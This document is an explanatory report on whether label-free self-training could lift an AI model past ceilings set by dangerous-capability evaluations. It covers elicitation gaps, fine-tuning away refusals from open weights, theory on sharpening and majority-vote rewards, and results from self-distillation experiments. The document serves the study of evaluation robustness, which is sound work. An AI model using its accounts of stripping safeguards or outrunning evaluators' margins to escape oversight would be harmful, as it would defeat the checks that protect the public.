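# Label-free self-training and the ceilings set by dangerous-capability evaluations

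## What a capability ceiling claims, and how self-training could break it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on their own models, and some governments run them too. When a model does poorly, the developer often treats the result as a capability ceiling (a level of ability the model will not exceed under stated conditions) and uses it to decide how much protection the model needs.

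Label-free self-training methods train a model on its own outputs, without correct answers or a stronger model to learn from, and without any outside check on what it writes. Several research groups have raised scores on harmless benchmarks this way, at low cost. It is still unknown whether the same training can lift a model past a ceiling that an evaluator has already reported.

### From a score to a ceiling

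*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses test results to make decisions. Analysts start with a threat model, a concrete account of who might use AI to do severe harm and by what steps. From this they derive a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to do that harm, compared with the tools they already have. Evaluators cannot test the threshold directly, since that could mean watching an amateur try to build a bioweapon. They instead use proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen or a trial in which participants attempt something difficult with the model's help. They decide which proxy score would correspond to the threshold and set an alarm level somewhat below that score.

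That distance is the safety margin, or safety buffer. Developers often state it in months or in training computation because it is meant to leave time to prepare safeguards before a later model crosses the threshold. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a summary of the European Union's code for AI developers, also describes risk tiers with built-in margins. If the model stays below the alarm level, the developer can argue that it cannot do the harm and therefore needs no costly protection against it. Shah and colleagues call this an "inability" case.

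In June 2026 Anthropic claimed such a ceiling for its model Claude Mythos 5. It treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level it labels CB-1, but judged that the model fell short of CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For the later Mythos 5.1, according to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, Anthropic ran automated tests and tests with human participants. The company concluded that the model could not replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon.

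### Why the ceiling has to hold for the weights

Customers use a product built around a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer adds filters and instructions, and also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A test of the product can therefore give a much lower score than a test of the weights. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, yet Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on skills like writing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8.

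Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without the filters, and removing its refusals takes only a little more work. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. The release version scored zero on one set of free-response biology questions because it refused to answer. A short round of further training that rewarded compliance cut refusals on unsafe prompts to nearly 0% and left general ability intact. They call testing only the developer's released version a "key flaw" of earlier safety tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that the gap in dangerous capability between a safeguarded model and one with its safeguards removed widened with model size in the two model families it examined.

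Evaluators' standard answer to this is to test a "helpful-only" variant that does not refuse, as Anthropic did when it measured how well Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. Such a test recovers abilities that refusals were hiding, but self-training might raise the ability itself. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, points out that fine-tuning changes the model, so it can expose things that no behavioural test of the unchanged model could. A useful ceiling therefore has to cover every set of weights that someone could reach from the tested model with modest effort.

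### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance from a model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several responses, and having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which the gains from such techniques matched those from five to twenty times more training computation. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, also counts as elicitation.

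The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation recorded and the score the same weights reach with more or better elicitation. It can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of memory-overflow vulnerabilities. Without changing the weights, another team gave the model a better program for organising its work and using tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that researchers have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release.

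Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability and never upper ones. A success proves that the model can do the task, whereas a failure may only show that the evaluator did not try the right thing. Taken at full strength this would make every ceiling worthless, but they allow an exception that matters here. For misuse by people, the evaluator need not find everything the model could ever do. It is enough to be better than the attackers at finding it. (Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* rests the bound on a similar comparison between testers and adversaries.)

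A capability ceiling is a conditional claim that people with a certain level of skill, money and access will not get more than the stated capability out of the weights. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without this condition, a statement about capability applies only to one test configuration.

### Sampling, training and scoring

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each one according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and the model gives A a probability of 40%, B 25%, C 20% and D 15%. The table uses this question to illustrate the terms the experiments depend on.

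| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A setting T that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw: each p becomes p^(1/T), rescaled so that the total is 1 | At T = 0.5, A rises from 40% to 56%; at T = 2 it falls to 32% |
| Greedy decoding | Always taking the most probable token | The model answers A every time |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training that raises the probability p of example responses by reducing a loss, −ln p | Raising A from 40% to 80% cuts the loss from 0.92 to 0.22 |
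| Reinforcement learning | Training on the model's own attempts, which makes attempts with above-average reward more likely | Three of eight attempts say A and earn 1, the rest earn 0; the average is 0.375, so training favours A |
| pass@1 | The chance that one attempt is correct | 40% |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct | For k = 5, 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% |
| Majority vote (maj@k) | Sampling k answers and taking the most frequent | Nine samples with four As, two Bs, two Cs and one D give A |

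The 92% for pass@5 overstates the model's ability in one respect, because someone still has to recognise the right answer among the five. That may be easy for a hacking task, where the exploit either works or fails, but it may take an expert to judge advice on a laboratory procedure. A majority vote doesn't require anyone to recognise the right answer, and with enough samples it gives A almost every time.

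This example also shows how a model could improve with no answers to learn from. If it is trained to give the answer that a vote would have produced, its pass@1 on this question rises from 40% towards 100%, even though nobody involved knew that A was correct. But if the model had given A 25% of the time and B 40%, B would win the vote, and the same training would push pass@1 towards zero.

### What "label-free" excludes, and what it still needs

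Label-free self-training uses no answer key, no worked solutions and no teacher, meaning a stronger model whose responses the trainee copies. It also uses no checker, meaning anything outside the model that separates good outputs from bad ones, such as a human grader, a set of software tests or a target machine that an attack either takes over or does not.

Two kinds of training remain possible. One is supervised fine-tuning on the model's raw samples, as in simple self-distillation. The other is reinforcement learning with an intrinsic reward, which is computed only from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its answers. In the table's example, the trainer would reward A, without looking anything up, because it was the most common answer, chosen in three of eight attempts.

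The trainer still needs prompts, which are questions or tasks from the domain, but not their solutions. The trainer also needs the model's weights, or a service that fine-tunes them on request, and some computation to generate the samples and run the training.

This list is short compared with what OpenAI used in its own worst-case test. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and a budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. Their biology data included public question sets, material that OpenAI had developed with specialists, and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by another model. They say that assembling some of these datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has. Label-free training would remove that obstacle.

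Self-training might remove another obstacle. Barnett and Thiergart object that evaluators cannot use fine-tuning to bring out abilities beyond what humans can demonstrate, because nobody has the examples to train on. Self-training needs no such examples. Evaluators can run it too, and if it takes few resources for an attacker, the same is true for them.

### Who could do it

The most obvious candidates are users of open weights, which anyone may download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four groups: ordinary users, who change nothing; skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning tools; professional teams; and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the original developer's. Skilled developers could run a procedure that needs only prompts and moderate computation, at least on models small enough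 to train on one machine. Once a capable team publishes a modified model, ordinary users can download it too, and the original developer cannot recall either version. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.

Evaluators normally have advantages over outsiders, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune. Barnett and Thiergart point out that theft of the weights cancels these advantages, and they cite experts who believed in 2024 that determined states could already steal frontier weights.

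Customers with fine-tuning access send training data to the developer, who adjusts a copy of the model and runs it for them, so they never hold the weights. The developer can inspect the data and withdraw the service, but Shah and colleagues warn that screening is hard because even harmless-looking datasets can remove safeguards. A file of the model's own answers to technical questions might well look harmless.

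The last actor is the developer, acting without bad intent. Developers keep training models after testing them, and if that later training includes self-training, the old score comes from a model that has since changed. Tse and colleagues ask developers to re-test after any material change in training methods. This is the easiest of the four cases to handle because the developer knows the training took place.

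### The argument

The case that self-training could break a ceiling comes to this. For some model, and for some actor whom the ceiling is meant to cover:

1. The gain is real: the model gets better at the tasks.
2. The gain exceeds what evaluators already elicit by other means.
3. The gain appears on dangerous tasks.
4. The gain is cheap enough to fall outside the evaluator's safety margin.

Self-training makes the ceiling wrong for that actor if and only if all four conditions hold. If any one fails, the ceiling could still be wrong for other reasons.

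A model's score can rise without any gain in ability, for instance when training only teaches it to format its answers as the marking program expects. Even a real gain may not raise an evaluator's estimate if the evaluator already samples many answers and reports the majority vote. A model that has learned to give the majority answer on its first attempt needs fewer samples, but it only matches the score the evaluator already reported. This is less reassuring for long tasks, such as a week-long intrusion into a network, because they do not end in a short answer on which samples can agree.

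Transfer to dangerous tasks is also doubtful because developers sometimes filter hazardous material out of the training data, and a model cannot easily give consistent answers about facts it never learned. Wallace and colleagues found that majority voting did not improve gpt-oss's performance on two biology tests. This is weak evidence against the threat, since training a model to imitate the majority vote has little benefit when voting doesn't improve its answers.

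The condition about cost depends on how evaluators set their margins. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a score of 60, the alarm level is 50 and the model scored 42. A gain of 5 points leaves the model below the alarm level. A gain of 12 takes it past the alarm level but not the threshold, so the margin works as intended. A gain of 20 takes it past the threshold and breaks the ceiling. Whether evaluators should have allowed for those 20 points depends on who could obtain them. If they assumed the gain would require a professional team, expert data and a million dollars, but one developer can achieve it with a list of unanswered questions, then they misjudged who could obtain it when they set the margin.

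Written rules give limited guidance on how much elicitation is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to fine-tune models during testing and to extrapolate its effort to the resources of the relevant threat actors, but notes that the company could have specified how much computation the fine-tuning uses. Shah and colleagues concede that there will always be another way to improve a model's score, and leave that question open.

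## What theory says about when training on one's own samples helps

A model that trains on its own outputs receives no new facts about the world. Under the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, processing data cannot increase the information the data carries about something else. The samples come from the model's weights and the prompts come without answers, so it is puzzling that such training should make a model better at mathematics, let alone at anything dangerous.

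Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the inequality but explain how self-training could still help. They propose that a model can hold knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out, and that training on well-chosen samples makes it come out often. If they are right, any ability that self-training produces was already present in the weights that the evaluator tested. The important quantity for a ceiling is then how much sampling the evaluator would have needed to see that ability.

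### Easy to score, hard to find

A language model needs only one pass over a finished response to compute its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most probable response is much harder, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Huang and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

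Ordinary decoding can miss the most likely response even when responses are only two tokens long. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. After X, four continuations are equally likely, so each complete response that begins with X has probability 0.15. After Y, one continuation has probability 0.9, which gives that response a probability of 0.36. It is the most likely response, but greedy decoding never reaches it because it starts with X. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes this worse by raising the chance of starting with X from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling them instead lowers that chance to 41%. Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that adjusting tokens one at a time cannot in general reproduce this sharpening of whole responses, because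 the right adjustment depends on everything that could follow.

Huang and colleagues study training that narrows the gap between scoring good responses and finding them. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards responses with high self-reward, their term for an intrinsic reward. The self-reward they analyse is the log-probability, r(y | x) = log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to response y on prompt x. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives probability at least 1 − δ to the response that was most likely under the starting model. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the trained model must give that response a probability of at least 90% on at least 95% of prompts. In practice, a lower probability is enough, because greedy decoding always finds a response that has more than half the probability.

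Correctness does not appear in this definition. A model could be perfectly sharpened and wrong about everything.

### What it costs to find the best response

The cost of sharpening depends on coverage, the probability that the starting model puts on the response that training is meant to bring out. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C = E[1 / p(best response)]

Here p(best response) is the starting model's probability for its own most likely response, and the average E is over prompts. A response with probability p takes 1/p samples on average to appear, so a large C means poor coverage. Because C is an average of reciprocals, a few prompts where this probability is very low can dominate it. If the best response has probability 0.4 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C is about 501.

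Their fine-tuning algorithm has three steps:

1. Take n prompts and sample N responses to each from the starting model.
2. Score every response by its log-probability under that model, and keep the likeliest one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the n responses kept.

This can go wrong in two ways. All N samples may miss the best response, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. To find it with 95% certainty takes 29 samples if p is 0.1 and about 3,000 if p is 0.001. Or there may be too few prompts for the model to learn the general pattern. The bound has one term for each:

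share of prompts left unsharpened ≲ (1/δ) · log(|Π|/ρ) / n + C / N*

In this formula, |Π| is the number of models that training could produce, ρ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and N* is N divided by log(2/δ). The ≲ sign omits constant factors. To reduce the unsharpened share to ε, the trainer needs about C · log|Π| / (δε²) samples in total, ignoring some logarithmic factors. Doubling C doubles the number of samples needed, and halving ε quadruples it.

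The theorem assumes that some model in the class can reproduce the best-of-N choices exactly, which Huang and colleagues describe as a standard assumption but far from a trivial one. They also prove a lower bound that nearly matches. For some classes of models, any method that works by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities needs on the order of C · log|Π| / ε² samples. (They give a variant that draws more samples on the harder prompts and so gets away with 1/ε in place of 1/ε², so the limit is for methods that sample every prompt equally.)

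The theorem behind the lower bound establishes that hard classes of models exist, but a given model with poor coverage may or may not belong to one. The bound is therefore too weak to support the safety argument that a model which almost never produces a working attack has poor coverage, so self-training would require too many samples.

### How exploration can get round coverage

The reinforcement-learning version drops the filtering step and rewards the model directly for high log-probability under the starting model. Training maximises

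E[r(y | x)] − β · KL(π_new, π_start)

where KL is a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for moving. This problem has an exact solution. The best new model multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. When r is the log-probability, that amounts to raising each probability to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1 this is the squaring used above, and as β shrinks, all the probability gathers on the likeliest response.

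In its plain form, this version uses only two responses per prompt, but it still depends on coverage. It also requires the most likely response to be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other, for some margin γ above zero. If the top two responses are almost tied, their rewards are almost equal, and training would have to be extremely precise to separate them. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it keeps the more likely of the two, however small the difference.

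The dependence on coverage disappears when the algorithm explores, meaning it gets a bonus for trying responses unlike those it has already seen. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for such an algorithm that replaces C with a measure of how much the score of one response reveals about the scores of others. They give the example of a model whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of d known features of the response, plus a constant for each prompt. Once the algorithm has scored enough varied responses to work out the d weights, it can identify the most likely response without having sampled it. For such models, C can grow exponentially with d, while the number of samples exploration needs grows only polynomially.

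This is the theory's least reassuring result for anyone who sets ceilings, because it means that training could, in principle, reach a response that is rare under ordinary sampling. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Huang and colleagues call the linear model stylised, since anyone who knew its weights could sharpen it by rescaling them, and they did not run the exploring algorithm on a real language model. Exploration also only makes it easier to reach the response that the starting model rates highest, which may be wrong.

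### Fifty samples, seven models, six tasks

Huang and colleagues first tested whether likelihood is a useful guide to quality by using it to select responses, without any training. They used seven models, including Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, all small or old by 2026 standards. The six tasks were school mathematics (GSM8k), competition mathematics (MATH), true-or-false logic puzzles (ProntoQA), and multiple-choice questions in college biology, physics and chemistry. For each question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1 and kept the most likely one.

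Selecting the most likely of several sampled responses beat a single random draw in every pairing of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, though each task had at least one model that improved, and each model improved on at least one task. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples, and in some pairings accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. Sometimes this was because the model was poor at the task, so its likelihoods were a bad guide. In other cases the selection favoured short responses, whose probabilities are products of fewer factors below 1, and so discarded the written reasoning that the model needed. Dividing the log-probability by the length, or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger gains.

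With 50 samples, nearly every question had at least one correct response. This is weak evidence of good coverage, because 50 guesses at a true-or-false question will almost always include a right answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of pass@k on multiple-choice tests.

These experiments also don't fully match the theorems. A written solution of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about one in five million, so 50 draws are very unlikely to include the single likeliest text. Huang and colleagues address this by proving relaxed versions of their results, in which any response of nearly maximal likelihood counts as a success. Majority voting avoids the problem by pooling all texts that end in the same answer.

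They then trained on the selected responses for four pairings where selection had worked well. The table compares one randomly sampled answer from the trained model with the starting model's greedy answer.

| Model and task | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MATH | +19.2% (± 2.4) |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | +12.5% (± 1.1) |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, GSM8k | +1.8% (± 0.6) |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +8.9% (± 5.6) |

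Training can store in the weights the gains that would otherwise require selecting among 50 samples each time. The reported gains may overstate what training would usually achieve, because Huang and colleagues picked promising pairings, tried a range of training settings and reported the best checkpoint of each run. Without an answer key, nobody could choose a checkpoint by its accuracy. In the Mistral run, the model got much worse at first and was recovering for about 90% of training.

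### The majority-vote update

When the intrinsic reward is agreement, a response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. He et al. work out how this reward changes the model's probabilities.

Let p be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. The training objective is the same as before, average reward minus β times the distance moved, so the exact solution again multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Responses with the majority answer gain a factor of e^(1/β). The others gain a factor of e^0, which is 1. Before rescaling, the probabilities add up to p · e^(1/β) + (1 − p). Dividing by that sum gives the new probability of the majority answer:

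p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the majority answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether or not it is right.

He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and each update makes progress. In the limit, the model always gives the initial majority answer, and the responses that reach it keep the same relative proportions as in the starting model. If every update reached the exact solution, the gap between p and 1 would eventually shrink by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. Real training steps go only part of the way, so convergence is slower.

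The second assumption, as stated in the theorem, requires only that p rises at every step, so p could still level off at a value such as 0.7. The proof uses a stronger condition, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution.

To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. Over 50 steps, the probability of the majority answer rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8%, and the majority answer never changed. This supports the theorem, but under favorable conditions, since their training usually uses eight samples. When the leading answer has a probability of 10%, it appears about once in eight draws, so the winner of the vote is close to random.

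They extend the analysis to rewards based on the model's confidence and find the same tendency to concentrate on what the starting model already favoured. (Their longer training runs, in which scores rise and then fall, belong with the experiments on such rewards.)

### A hundred questions

Suppose an evaluation has 100 questions. On 60 of them, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4, more often than any other answer. On the other 40, it gives the right answer with probability 0.3, but one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45. Suppose also that training follows the formula exactly, with β = 1.

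| Full updates | Right answer, on the 60 | Right answer, on the 40 | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 36% | 97% |
| 1 | 64% | 17% | 45% | 91% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 53% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 57% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.4% | 60% | 61% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60% | 60% |

If an evaluator had used pass@1 to set the ceiling, it would be 36%, and label-free training would take the model 24 points past it. A majority vote over many samples would have given about 60% before any training. Training lowers pass@8, because the starting model gets at least one right answer in eight samples on almost every question, while the fully sharpened model gets the 40 questions wrong in every sample.

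Whether the training breaks the ceiling depends on the task and on which of these numbers the evaluator recorded. The starting model with eight attempts is more dangerous than the trained one if an attacker can tell success from failure. If nobody can tell, the trained model is more useful, although a vote over the starting model's answers would work equally well.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports this pattern in real models. It compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks of agent tasks, and found that post-training pushes tasks towards being always solved or never solved. The base models had far lower pass@1 but often overtook their post-trained versions when allowed enough attempts. The models had gone through ordinary post-training, which can use correct answers and outside checks, so the result shows that sharpening is common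 but doesn't show what label-free training would do.

More votes would not recover the 40 lost questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a vote can go wrong. The sample may be unlucky, so that its winner differs from the answer the model gives most often overall, or the model's most frequent answer may itself be wrong. For questions with two possible answers, where the right one has probability q, they show that the chance of an unlucky sample of m votes is at most e^(−2m(q − 1/2)²). With q = 0.6, that bound is 53% for 32 votes and 2% for 200. The bound is the same with q = 0.4, but there extra votes make the wrong answer more certain to win, and the votes themselves don't show whether the model's most frequent answer is right.

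A different reward might do better on such questions. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, object that a majority vote discards every answer except the most common one. In their example, a wrong answer appears seven times and the right one four times, so the right one gets no reward. They instead reward each answer according to its share of the samples and the model's certainty while writing it, with a bonus for answers that are rare but confident. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a small model trained this way scored 19.8%, compared with 15.8% for the majority-vote reward. The test has 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem. The method is still label-free and still relies on an internal signal that happens to correlate with correctness. But it shows that the theorem of He and colleagues applies to particular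 rewards, and that label-free training need not always favor the majority answer.

### Why long tasks strain coverage

Most tasks that worry evaluators take many steps. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, the model gets each step right with probability 0.8, and the steps are independent. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.8³⁰, or about once in 800 tries. An evaluator who makes ten attempts will see no successes about 99% of the time, and may well conclude that the model cannot carry out the attack.

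Suppose a model in self-training takes the correct action with probability 0.8 at each step of a 30-step task. The fully correct run is then the most likely run, so selection by likelihood would pick it if it were sampled. Sampling it at least once with 95% probability takes about 2,400 runs per prompt, or 2.4 million runs for a thousand prompts. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that if the most likely token at each of H steps has probability at most a, the coverage coefficient is at least of order a^(−H). For a = 0.8 and H = 100, a^(−H) is about five billion.

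The attack's overall success rate is very sensitive to the success rate of each step. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the 30-step attack works about once in 24 tries, and at 0.95 it works about once in five. Real agents can also notice a mistake and go back, which the independence assumption rules out. A trainer might be able to split the task into steps, each of which has excellent coverage on its own. If training on the steps separately raised each one's success rate from 0.8 to 0.99, the whole attack would succeed 74% of the time. The trainer would need to compare or score answers to each step in isolation, which is plausible for some parts of an intrusion and much less so for others.

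Repeating the training might also seem to overcome a poor starting model, since a slightly better model gives slightly better samples for the next round. Fu and colleagues claim to prove that it does. They first show that for some models, the share of prompts on which a single round fails must be at least about √(C · log|Π| / n), where n is now the number of samples. They then give a bound for T rounds in which C appears only in a term that shrinks exponentially with T, and conclude that repetition removes the dependence on the starting model's quality.

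The bound supports only a weaker conclusion, because besides the shrinking term it contains a fixed term of size 1/√c. Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its own top response on any prompt in any round, including the round before training starts. A starting model with poor coverage therefore has a small c, and 1/√c is always at least as large as √C, the quantity that was supposed to disappear. Repetition improves the bound by a factor of about two at most. The result also concerns the probability that the final model gives to its own top response, which may have changed during training. Fu and colleagues describe the process as reaching internal consistency, which a model can do while still making errors.

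### When confidence tracks correctness

All of these results leave open whether the likeliest response is any good. Tomihari and Sato give an exact condition. Let each response's probability be raised to a power α and rescaled, so that α = 1 is the starting model and larger values mean more sharpening. Let R(α) be the average true reward on a given question, for example the chance of a correct answer. Then

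dR/dα = Cov(true reward, log-probability)

with the covariance taken over responses to that question, under the sharpened probabilities. A little more sharpening helps exactly when correct responses are, on average, likelier than incorrect ones at that point. The total gain is the sum of these covariances along the way.

The covariance can change sign as the model sharpens. Suppose the right answer to a question has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.35, and 35 other wrong answers have 0.01 each, with each answer treated as a single response. At α = 2 the right answer rises to 0.42, because the 35 scattered answers lose almost all their probability. It falls back to 0.35 at α = 4 and to 0.18 at α = 10, and it approaches zero as α increases further. Moderate sharpening therefore helps on this question, but the majority-vote reward never does. That reward treats all answers except the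 most common one alike, so a right answer in second place loses probability from the first update.

Predicting gains from the majority vote alone can miss some improvements. If the reward is likelihood and the errors are scattered, a run that stops early can improve even on questions where the vote is wrong.

Tomihari and Sato tested the condition in several ways. A model with random weights, whose likelihoods have nothing to do with mathematics, scored zero on a set of 500 competition problems before and after sharpening. With artificial rewards that they built to correlate more or less with log-probability, the gain from sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance. And when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on sharpened samples for 500 other problems, its accuracy on a single ordinary draw went from 51% to 64%. (They obtained the samples by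 power sampling, a slow procedure for drawing from the sharpened distribution without training.)

Huang and colleagues offer broader evidence that correct responses tend to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones, a pattern they found in every pairing of model and task they examined. But Tomihari and Sato's condition requires likelihood to help choose between answers to the same question, and Huang and colleagues pooled responses to different questions. Easy questions may produce responses that are both likelier and more often right, which could create the pattern even if likelihood didn't help choose between answers to any one question. The gains from best-of-50 selection are better evidence because each selection is among answers to the same question. These gains also come from mathematics, logic and textbook science, so they give little reason for confidence about laboratory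 work or network intrusion.

### Effects on other questions

The theorem of He and colleagues treats each question separately. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the model's answers to other questions, and the theorem does not account for this.

When a model trains on one question at a time, the results are much as predicted. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on 25 mathematics problems separately, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong and the model only became more certain of it, while in the other three the answer changed.

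Training on wrong answers can still improve a model's performance on other problems. In one experiment, the model trained on each of six problems for which its most confident answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. However, these two were not a random choice. Both had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so it was evidently already close to answering them correctly. A less selective test used 32 training problems on which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. Training entrenched the wrong answers, but the model still improved on two sets of competition problems.

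In the example of the 100 questions, then, 60% is a prediction, not a strict limit. Wang and colleagues tested this by listing the problems that a majority vote solved before training and tracking them through training. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a small Llama model came to solve about 90% of the listed problems, and a Qwen model nearly all of them. Both also solved some that the vote had got wrong. An evaluator's forecast based on the vote could therefore be somewhat too low or too high.

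Training on majority answers can also severely reduce accuracy on other questions. In one experiment, He and colleagues computed the majority answers to 1,024 prompts once and then made 1,024 updates towards them. The model came to agree perfectly with those answers, but its score on three competition benchmarks dropped to zero. Sharpening question by question cannot explain this, because it would only make the model give its original majority answer to each question, right or wrong. The updates must have damaged something that the benchmarks had in common. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which agreement among samples approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero, though that model had started at only 0.8% on that test.

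A rival theory is based on the links between questions. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that several label-free methods, including debate between copies of a model, search for the set of answers that is most compressible and jointly predictable. They prove that, among a family of methods that favour short descriptions, this search optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy when a pretrained model supplies the initial probabilities. Under this theory, a model could abandon its most frequent answer to one question because it fits badly with its other answers, which could not happen if each question were sharpened separately. Qiu and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary.

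## Experiments that train on raw, unchecked samples

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning algorithm samples many responses to each prompt and keeps the most likely one. A simpler method samples one response per prompt and trains on it without checking whether it is correct. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this method at Apple on six open models and called it simple self-distillation (SSD). All six scored higher on programming problems afterwards. The model that improved most went from solving 42.4% of problems on the first attempt to 55.3%.

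### The recipe

Zhang and colleagues started from 10,168 competitive-programming problems and used none of the solutions. For each model they did the following:

1. Sample one answer to each problem, at a chosen temperature and truncation.
2. Throw out empty answers and single-line stubs, and keep everything else without running or checking it.
3. Fine-tune the model on the remaining answers with the ordinary supervised loss.
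4. Run the trained model at a temperature and truncation chosen for it.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the model draws one. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the researchers sampled the training answers at temperature 1.6 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.8. They ran the trained model at temperature 0.9 and the original model at 0.7, the temperature its developer recommends.

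The method depends on sampling with truncation or at a temperature other than 1, so that the samples follow different probabilities from the model's own. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities. Samples drawn at temperature 1 without truncation already follow the model's own probabilities, so training on them produces no change on average.

Training used eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and 32 examples per step. Instruct models, which answer fairly directly, trained for 2,500 steps, or about eight passes through the data if each example contains one answer. Thinking models, which reason at length before answering, trained for 300 steps, or just under one pass.

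### Results on programming problems

The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition problems published between February and May 2025. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each problem. They also report results on v5, which has 374 mostly older problems.

| Model | v6 pass@1 | v6 pass@5 | v5 pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
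| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 12.7 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 69.1 → 69.9 |
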